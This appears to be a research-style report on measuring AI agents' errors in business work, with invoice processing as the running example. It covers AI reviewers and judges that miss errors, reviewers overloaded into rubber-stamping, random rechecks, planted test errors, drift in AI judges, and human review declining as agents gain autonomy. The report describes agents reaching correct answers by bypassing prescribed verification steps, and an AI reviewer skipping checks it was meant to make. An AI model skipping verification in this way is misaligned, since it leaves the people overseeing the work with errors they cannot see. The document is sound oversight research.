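| AI reviewer | Misreported citations | Wrong numbers | Wrong mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, without tools | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% |
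| The same model, free to run code and fetch papers | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% |
| Skepthical, which must retrieve and read cited papers | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% |

Letting reviewers fetch the cited papers made little difference to how many citation errors they caught, but requiring them to read the papers appears to have made a large difference. The requirement may not explain all of that difference, because Skepthical, the system that had it, also combines models from three companies. Skepthical is also the researchers' own system, and the margins of error are wide.

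Skepthical lost its advantage on the machine-learning papers, where it caught 53.3% of citation errors and three systems without compulsory retrieval caught about 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' training had covered that literature better than it covered astrophysics. A model's training data would not normally include a company's delivery receipts, so an AI reviewer of invoices is likely to benefit from compulsory retrieval, as Skepthical did on the astrophysics papers.

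### An AI reviewer that trusted the drafter

A reviewer can have access to good evidence and not look at it. Lijo gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-page briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

In the main test, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. The reviewer checked each brief twice, once with the true error rate in its instructions and once with a false rate of 3%. With the false rate, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. It passed a wrong figure in 9 of the 40 briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

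The extra errors escaped because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Lijo cites research on code review in which removing misleading information restored detection, but warning the AI reviewer about it did not.

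The experiment doesn't establish how people behave. The instructions set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. With those figures, a full check saves time on average only when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, so a reviewer that relied on the 3% figure was right to skip it. An employee deciding whether to check may be tired, worry about blame or remember last month's mistake, and she rarely has an exact error rate to work from.

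People can also miss errors while they are still looking. The BMJ's reviewers had the whole paper, and participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues had the whole review or question. The AI reviewer, by contrast, caught every planted error when it checked all nine figures. The result therefore applies most directly to companies that use one AI system to check another, though it comes from a single model.

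### When approval becomes a formality

Reviewers may also stop checking properly because there is too much to check. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that real review requires that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs not exceed the time reviewers have. Otherwise, they have to skip some items or check each one less thoroughly.

Suppose the manufacturer has four reviewers, and the number of invoices its agent handles grows by 30% a year. The agent still gets 5% wrong, and inspection time (κ) stays at 5 minutes. The earlier formula then gives these monthly figures:

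| | Invoices | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | 3.8 | 268 | 232 |
| After two years | 16,900 | 2.3 | 309 | 536 |
| After five years | 37,129 | 1.0 | 347 | 1,510 |

The reviewers catch more errors every year, so a manager who sees only that number may think control is improving, even though missed errors rise more than sixfold. The last row may understate the missed errors, because a reviewer with one minute may not have time to open the receipt. The audit record will still show a named approver for every payment.

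Some real-world evidence suggests that reviewers are more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who got fewer hours for each application when they were promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical, though, and concerns places such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. A manufacturer can decide how many invoices to give its agent, so it can avoid the overload by increasing that number more slowly.

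AI can produce work faster than its users can read it. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of AI agents do research in several fields. In a few weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 British and American scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

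### Fewer reviews, other models and better screens

If reviewers can't check every invoice properly, they could spend longer on fewer invoices, but this catches more errors only if the company picks invoices that are more likely to contain them. Suppose the four reviewers spend 9.6 minutes on each of 4,000 invoices and catch about 85% of the errors in them. If errors are spread evenly, those invoices contain 200 errors and the reviewers catch 171, fewer than the 268 they would have caught by briefly checking all 10,000. If the selected invoices contain 80% of all errors, the reviewers catch 341. The selection must contain about 63% of all errors to match the brief check of every invoice.

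Confidence scores can sometimes direct reviewers to likely errors. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two review tasks, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half of the examples where it was least confident. Those scores came from specialised classifiers that the researchers had adjusted to make their confidence more accurate, and an invoice agent's scores may be less reliable. A company would also have to check some high-confidence cases at random, because reviewing only the low-confidence half would miss the eighth error. The apartment experiments suggest also flagging unusual inputs, such as a supplier's first invoice in a new currency.

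AI reviewers can add capacity and are most useful when they make different mistakes. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the number found from 71 to 93. Since all the remaining errors were omissions, the company should also use ordinary code to check that every required document and field is present. It should keep claims about the agent's past accuracy out of the AI reviewer's instructions.

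An AI reviewer can also be a waste of money. In another test by Lijo, one model wrote 20 briefs and a stronger one checked every line. There were no errors to find, and the process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

Naito objects that a person who approves work because an unverified AI checker passed it is certifying something nobody has reviewed. The objection is weaker if the company regularly tests the checker on invoices with known errors, but the company then has to keep testing it as the models change.

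Of these remedies, arranging the evidence so that it is easier to check has the best experimental support, although most of that support comes from experiments with mazes and short questions, not from accounts departments. The manufacturer could go further than the comparison screen and have the reviewer enter the received quantity herself before she sees the agent's recommendation. This would resemble the third apartment experiment, in which people made their own estimates first.

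Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research that made people think for themselves, for example by making them wait before they saw an explanation. These people accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. For the manufacturer, the extra step would mean more late payments to suppliers who had delivered everything they billed for, so it probably makes sense only for large invoices.

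## Estimating the errors that nobody noticed

However the manufacturer arranges its reviews, its figures include only the errors that somebody caught. To estimate how many were missed, it has to recheck work that everyone considers finished. The recheck requires only that work and the documents it should agree with, not access to the model.

### Rechecking a random sample

Each month, the company could use a random number generator to pick 400 of its 10,000 paid invoices and have someone recheck them. It should pick them from the bank statement rather than the agent's log, which may omit payments. That person should work out what the company owed before seeing the agent's decision or the first reviewer's approval.

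Reviewers who can see an earlier answer may be influenced by it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people labelled an AI system's outputs on a form that displayed an AI judge's verdict. The researchers could not rule out that the verdict influenced the labels, because their check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

The recheck also has to start from the original documents, not from values the system extracted. Bajaj cites Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, as a case where people audited a system's output but treated that output as the truth. Discrepancies the software produced led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post office branches.

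If 10 of the 400 invoices are wrong, the estimated rate of escaped errors is 2.5%, or 250 a month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 450. At ten minutes per invoice, the recheck takes about 67 hours. Some invoices will be impossible to verify, such as a maintenance bill without a timesheet. If there are 20 of these, the company should report that between 2.5% and 7.5% of the sample was wrong, rather than count those 20 as correct.

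*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how SNAP, the American food assistance programme, uses random samples in this way. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households, and its auditors reread each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information. They count a payment as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. The official error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by total benefits, so the two can't cancel out. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

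The new interviews matter because the file contains no sign of a job that nobody disclosed. For an hourly maintenance bill, the equivalent check would be to ask the site manager whether the contractor was there.

### Why complaints and flagged cases mislead

Counting complaints takes less work than checking a random sample, but the count depends on who has a reason to complain. Suppose a company's checks miss 200 overpayments and 50 underpayments in a month. If suppliers report 10 of the overpayments and 45 of the underpayments, the company learns of 55 of the 250 errors. Judging by complaints alone, it would count less than a quarter of its errors and conclude that 82% of them are underpayments, when the true share is 20%.

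Users may also be satisfied with an error. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One described test sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user thought the system had done what they wanted.

Reviewing only flagged cases also gives a misleading estimate of the overall error rate. If an agent processes 10,000 invoices and marks 1,000 as uncertain, and reviewers find 300 errors among those, the 30% error rate applies only to the marked invoices, and the other 9,000 could contain no errors or hundreds.

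Flags are still useful for finding errors to correct. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews, choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The simulation assumes that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, a rate nobody has yet shown in practice. It also assumes that the AI would miss every error that isn't visible in them, so a count of flags would exclude those errors.

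### What a clean sample proves

A sample with no errors does not prove that there are none. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Clean cases | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors per 10,000 at that rate |
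|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 352 | 0.85% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |

The decision to stop reviewing depends on the third row. With the costs assumed earlier, checking is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate is below 0.85%, and Lijo calculates that it takes 352 clean cases to show that the rate is that low. These cases have to be sampled from the agent's decisions before anyone reviews them. A sample of paid invoices reveals only the errors that both the agent and the reviewers missed, so it can't show whether the agent would do as well alone.

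The test is also hard to pass. An agent that gets 0.5% of invoices wrong is good enough, but it has only a 17% chance of getting 352 in a row right. If one error turns up, the company needs about 560 cases in total to support the same bound. It can't discard the failed sample and draw new ones until one is clean, because even a poor agent will eventually produce a clean sample by luck.

The person rechecking can miss errors too. If she catches only 80% of them, finding none in 352 cases supports an upper bound of about 1.06% on the error rate. This bound applies only to the kinds of invoice and the version of the agent that the company sampled.

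### Sampling large payments more heavily

A simple random sample wastes effort if most of the money is in a few payments. If 600 of the 10,000 invoices exceed $10,000, a sample of 400 will include only about 24 of them. The company could instead recheck 200 large invoices and 200 small ones, then weight the results:

| | Large invoices | Small invoices |
|---|---|---|
| In the month | 600 | 9,400 |
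| Rechecked | 200 | 200 |
| Invoices each one represents | 3 | 47 |
| Errors found | 6 | 4 |
| Estimated errors in the month | 18 | 188 |
| Average size of an error | $4,000 | $150 |
| Estimated money in error | $72,000 | $28,200 |

The weighted estimate is 206 errors. Without the weights, the company would estimate 250 from the 10 errors found in 400 invoices. The large invoices account for 9% of the errors but 72% of the money. The drawback is a less precise count of errors in small invoices, since each error found or missed there changes the estimate by 47.

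The company can also check more invoices from groups where the result is harder to predict. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that human checks are most informative where the human verdict varies most, which may not be where AI judges are uncertain or disagree. For a group of invoices with error rate p, the standard deviation of the verdict is √(p(1 − p)), so the company should sample a group with 10% errors at about three times the rate of a group with 1%.

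### Planting errors

The company can test its reviewers by slipping invoices with known errors into their normal work. Suppose it plants 40 and they catch 28, a detection rate of 70%. If they also found 350 real errors that month, those should be about 70% of the total:

350 / 0.70 = 500 errors in all, so 150 escaped

Forty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 53% to 83%, which puts the number of undetected errors between about 70 and 300.

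This method is most likely to fail because planted errors are easier to find than real ones. It is easier to plant a misplaced decimal point than a realistic approval under an outdated policy. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, there are 700 real errors in all and 350 escape, more than twice the estimate. If the planted errors are harder to find than real ones, the estimate will be too high.

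Errors that turned up in the random recheck are better models for planted errors than those reviewers found in the past, because reviewers can already find the latter. The reviewers shouldn't know when a test is under way, or they may check more carefully than usual and make the estimate of escaped errors too low. The test harness must also block payment of any planted invoice they approve.

### Comparing two reviewers

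The company can also have two people check the same 2,000 invoices without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 50 imply a total of 100:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, which leaves about 20 that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

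The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails when reviewers share blind spots. If both use the same outdated policy and so can't recognise another 40 errors, their lists and the estimate of 100 stay the same. The true total is 140, including 60 errors that neither reviewer found.

A mixture of easy and hard errors has a similar effect. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 60 easy errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 60 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 60 errors, with about 41 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 88 errors instead of 120. It implies that both reviewers missed about 9 errors, when they actually missed about 41.

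In both cases the estimate is too low, which makes the company look safer than it is. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on prices and the other on quantities, their lists will have little in common and the formula will overestimate the total. Two AI reviewers are a risky pair because, as described earlier, their mistakes tend to overlap. A person and an AI system may be a better combination, as long as neither sees the other's findings.

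### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that labels another system's outputs as right or wrong. It could go through all 10,000 invoices, but it would make mistakes of two kinds. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong invoices that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct invoices that it leaves alone. If the true error rate is q, the share it flags is

flagged = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

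Solving for q gives the correction:

q = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 8% of invoices, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, then

q = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.76 = 5.3%

That is 526 wrong invoices, of which the judge flagged 421 and missed 105. The other 379 of its 800 flags were false alarms. Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges. The paper counts correct answers as the positive result, so it swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity used here.

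The company still needs a human-labelled sample, because it can learn the judge's accuracy only by comparing its verdicts with people's. But people could count the errors in that sample without the judge, which raises the question of what the judge adds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with prediction-powered inference. This method takes the share of invoices the judge flags and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounts errors in the human-labelled sample. If the judge flags 24 of the 300 invoices in that sample (8%) and people find 16 errors (5.3%), the method subtracts 2.7 points. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less predictive of the human ones.

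Chen and colleagues' formulas give these margins of error for the invoice agent, if people recheck 300 random invoices and the judge labels the other 9,700:

| How the company uses the 300 invoices | 95% margin around 5.3% |
|---|---|
| Counts the errors and ignores the judge | ±2.5 points |
| Corrects for sensitivity and specificity | ±3.2 points |
| Subtracts the judge's average excess | ±2.5 points |
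| Does the same, but gives the judge less weight | ±2.0 points |

The usual correction makes the estimate less precise than using no judge, because most invoices are correct and even a small uncertainty about the judge's false alarms has a large effect on the estimate. The refined method does help and is about as precise as having people recheck 480 invoices.

Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. For every judge, using the same number of human labels directly would have given a more precise result. On an easier benchmark, a judge did improve precision.

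The older correction, however, stays accurate when the agent's error rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if the human-labelled sample comes from a month with a different error rate. A company that rechecks a new random sample every month should therefore use prediction-powered inference, while one that reuses January's labels in June needs the older correction.

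A judge can also reduce human labelling, but this requires more data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* tests how many sessions an evaluator must observe before it can stop testing a system.

In a 2026 paper on pre-deployment testing, one method reduced the number of human labels by about 70% using a judge that was right 82% of the time. But it needed 8,943 sessions, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct.

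### When the judge changes

The assumption most likely to fail first is that the judge's accuracy stays the same. A vendor may update the model behind it, or someone may edit its instructions. If the true error rate stays at 5.3% and the company keeps using the old accuracy figures, the estimate moves like this:

| What changes | Invoices flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% | 5.3% |
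| Sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.93 | 10.8% | 9.0% |

An agent looks better than it is when its judge starts to miss more errors, and worse when the judge raises more false alarms.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the agent has changed. The company keeps a fixed set of cases with human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the cases never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of a judge with another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

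Li also tested the common practice of rerunning a standard statistical test each time a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for error. Li's method accounts for repeated testing, but a fixed set of old cases can't show that the judge performs poorly on a new kind of invoice.

The accuracy figures may also be wrong for a new agent, even if the judge hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of accuracy figures put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading the first model than the second, and the shared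 correction magnified the resulting error. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead. A manufacturer that replaces its agent should therefore measure the judge's accuracy again on the new agent.

Researchers don't always have the labels to do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The human-labelled sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on those. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

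With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were below zero.

### How companies evaluate their products now

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan et al., 2026) describes one of the more systematic ways of checking AI output, used at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and AI judges check them before anyone sees them. If a judge rejects an explanation, the model gets up to three more attempts, and the software drops the explanation if they all fail. During tests, people also rate about 300 explanations a week. If their ratings and the judges' verdicts start to diverge, Netflix adjusts the judges'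 instructions, subject to human review.

Kong and colleagues tested the judges on about 900 examples, of which 54% were failures, a far larger share than the system normally produces. The judges' agreement with people on those examples therefore measures how well the judges work, not how many bad explanations reach viewers. They also report that a five-week test with tens of millions of members led to no quality-related escalations. That is reassuring about serious problems, but viewers have little reason to report a slightly misleading description.

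The people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked less formally. Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, often as a thumbs up or down, and 12 began with what they called "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged whether it felt right. Three used AI judges. None of the ten practices the researchers identified was a blind recheck of randomly chosen finished work. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so practice may have improved since, and 19 people recruited partly through professional networks can't represent the whole industry.

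Several interviewees used informal checks to discover what could go wrong, which a company has to know before it can count errors. But these checks can't provide an error rate, because nobody chose the cases at random or defined in advance what would count as wrong.

### What sampling cannot tell a company

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning their results into improvements, partly because they couldn't tell from a bad score whether the cause was the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model's settings or a combination of these. One asked what her team would do about a score of 0.5 for how well answers matched their sources, and nobody had a plan.

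In the short-delivery case, a recheck would reveal the overpayment, but a reviewer would need the trace to tell whether the agent fetched the wrong receipt or misread the right one.

A sample also leaves most of the affected cases unidentified. If 10 errors among 400 invoices imply 250 in the month, the company can recover the money from only those 10, because it doesn't know which invoices contain the other 240. If the 10 errors share a cause, such as one prompt template, the version records described earlier would narrow the search.

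Rare, severe errors are the hardest to catch by sampling. If one of the month's 10,000 invoices is paid to a fraudulent bank account, a simple random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the company would have to recheck 9,500 invoices, and by then the money would be gone. A rule that compares every payment's account number with the supplier's approved details could stop the payment in time, but only if the system records both numbers and who last changed them.

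## Where companies give up inspection for capability

How far a company has to rely on sampling depends partly on choices it makes before the first invoice arrives. Several of these choices can give it a more capable system that is harder to inspect:

| Choice | What the company hopes to gain | Why errors become harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| A closed hosted model instead of open weights | Better answers, no servers to run | The vendor decides what the customer can see and when the model changes |
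| Longer runs without a person | Bigger tasks, fewer interruptions | Later steps build on early errors, and the reviewer has more steps to read |
| Several agents instead of one | A specialised or cheaper model for each part of the job | Each agent holds part of the evidence, and a handoff can lose some of it |
| Free planning instead of a fixed workflow | An agent that can deal with unusual cases | Runs take different paths, so a reviewer has no standard path to compare them with |
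| More output than staff can review | More finished work | Each item gets less attention, or none |

Longer runs are more likely to contain errors. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 10 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a run of 100 steps has about a 63% chance. A reviewer who waits until the end of the longer run to check it also has ten times as many steps to search.

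Handoffs between agents can hide an error even from someone who reads the record. Suppose one agent reads the documents and tells a second agent only that "the goods have arrived", leaving out that the receipt lists 460 units. The second agent's record shows a sensible decision based on the information it had, so a reviewer has to open the first agent's record to find the mistake.

### Strong models with little freedom

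*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what companies choose. Its data, collected between April and November 2025, come from interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot.

Seventeen of the 20 teams gave up inspection by choosing closed models. The other three used open models for reasons such as rules against sharing sensitive data or a volume of work that would have made a vendor's fees prohibitive. Engineers typically tried the most powerful models they could get and picked the one with the best results. They considered the fees negligible next to the salaries of the experts whose time the agent saved.

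This choice exposes a company to changes it didn't make. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. They call the problem "change nothing, change everything", because a vendor's update can alter how an agent plans and uses its tools while the team's own code and prompts stay the same. One team kept an old model running alongside a newer one because upgrades could break an agent whose prompts and tests suited the old model.

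When deciding how much freedom to give the agent, however, most teams gave up capability for control. Sixteen of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases used a predefined workflow. For example, an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, with some freedom within each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% relied on people and 52% used AI judges, often together.

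The sample probably overstates how careful companies are. The researchers recruited through their own networks and events for agent developers, and they could interview only teams whose employers allowed it. The fact that teams rely on people to evaluate an agent also doesn't show how many of its errors those people catch.

The teams' caution may not last. Asked about the biggest challenge in development, 38% of the survey's respondents ranked technical performance (which includes reliability) first, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Companies seem to restrict their agents mainly because the agents don't yet work well enough without restrictions. If so, they may remove the restrictions as models improve, even if no one has found another way to inspect the agents' work.

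### How far open models lag

A company that insists on open weights, which let it keep the same version and run its own tests, has to accept a less capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how many months open models lag behind the leading ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score has to exceed that of the earlier leading model.

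Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It adds that private tests may also overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade them. Since the release of DeepSeek's R1, the gap on Epoch AI's index has been three to seven months, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models. The newsletter cautions that standard tests run models in very simple software, while companies use the more elaborate harnesses the models were trained with.

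None of these estimates measures errors on invoices. Still, a lag of four to eight months is short for a routine task. A manufacturer whose closed model handled invoices well enough last winter can probably get similar general ability from an open model today. The lag matters more for work at the limit of what any model can do. Many companies may find the staff and equipment a bigger obstacle than the lag.

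### What a fixed procedure costs

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured what an agent loses when it has to work in an inspectable way. They gave four open models the same written business procedures in two forms. In one, the prompt contained the whole procedure and the agent worked through it freely. In the other, a server released one step at a time and held back the next until the agent reported a result. They ran 15,475 trials in 13 areas of business, such as classifying dangerous goods and sorting customer complaints.

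Agents given the whole procedure often reached the right answer without following it. In checks on business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed the prescribed verification tools. Similarly, an agent processing invoices could correctly approve a bill without opening the delivery receipt. An accuracy test would count that as a success, but an agent that kept skipping the receipt would later pay for 500 units when only 460 arrived.

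Schabert and Peters therefore also counted only the correct answers from runs that used at least half of the expected tools. They ran a separate comparison with one model, DeepSeek V3.2, that included the original, less precise procedures:

| How the model received the procedure | Correct answers | Correct, with the procedure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose, all at once | 60.8% | 60.6% |
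| Precise instructions, all at once | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| The same precise instructions, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Releasing one step at a time lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, but about four of those points were correct answers the model had reached without following the procedure, so a company that needs evidence for every answer would lose only 0.6 points.

In the main experiment, the three more capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy. The smallest model gained 6.5 points on the stricter measure, because it had struggled to keep track of the whole procedure. It had also been the least predictable, using an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per business area. The stepwise method did worse in areas where the agent needed to look ahead to choose the right branch.

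The evidence for better compliance is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The server withholds each step until the agent has reported on the last one, so part of the improvement follows from the design. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, compliance fell for two of the capable models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. They also used the step records to correct the procedures before the main test, but could not debug the version that delivered everything at once in the same way. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to models.

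An agent that sees one step at a time also can't notice that the procedure as a whole is wrong. In the earlier case of the outdated approval rule, it would also have sent the $45,000 invoice through standard approval, but its records would show which step to correct.

Fixed decision points also take staff time. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that help run recommendation systems, which choose what users see next. The agents may propose changes to the settings, but an operator decides whether to make them. At the scale of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, the paper budgets three to six person-months for each new line of business, plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month. It warns that giving too much weight to human decisions would destroy the efficiency that justified the agents.

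### How the limits loosen with use

More recent figures suggest that people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the vendor's own data on its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

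Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and the data don't show how many problems they missed. In separate data on companies using Anthropic's models through its API, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

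*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of software practitioners. About 52% said they checked the result after the agent finished, 40% let it run with little monitoring, and 31% reviewed changes step by step. Respondents could apparently choose more than one answer. About 70% paid more attention when the work was important or risky, but a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time.

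Vendors can also loosen the limits by changing a default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on several of its plans, an automated check would replace a person's approval of each action. In October, the company said it would extend the setting to most of its Claude apps and would email enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations. Anthropic says that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That could well be true, because people who approve hundreds of routine actions tend to stop reading them. But an overpayment of $960 for 40 missing units doesn't look like a dangerous command, so these tests are weak evidence that the check would catch ordinary business errors.

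*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, and says companies may relax the requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. This is sensible as long as the company measures reliability by randomly rechecking finished work rather than by counting the errors that reviewers happen to find.

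### When output doubles and reviewers fall behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that deliberately increased its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

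Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
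| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than their percentage did, because the total also grew. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If the "before" figures hold for early 2025, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start, and 99 of those 310 had no human review, about nine times as many.

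Despite this, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. He and colleagues report that the merge rate was essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

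A developer undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. A stable rate of undone changes could therefore mean that the automated reviewers did as well as the people they replaced, or that errors increased and fewer people noticed them. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which can't be used to tell which happened. The study covers one company with generous budgets for AI tools. Its main estimate is that AI increased a developer's output 1.46-fold, less than the observed doubling.

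Other evidence suggests that the decline in human review isn't universal. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost no changes without review, whoever wrote them. Projects that skip review appear to choose by risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research, the review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

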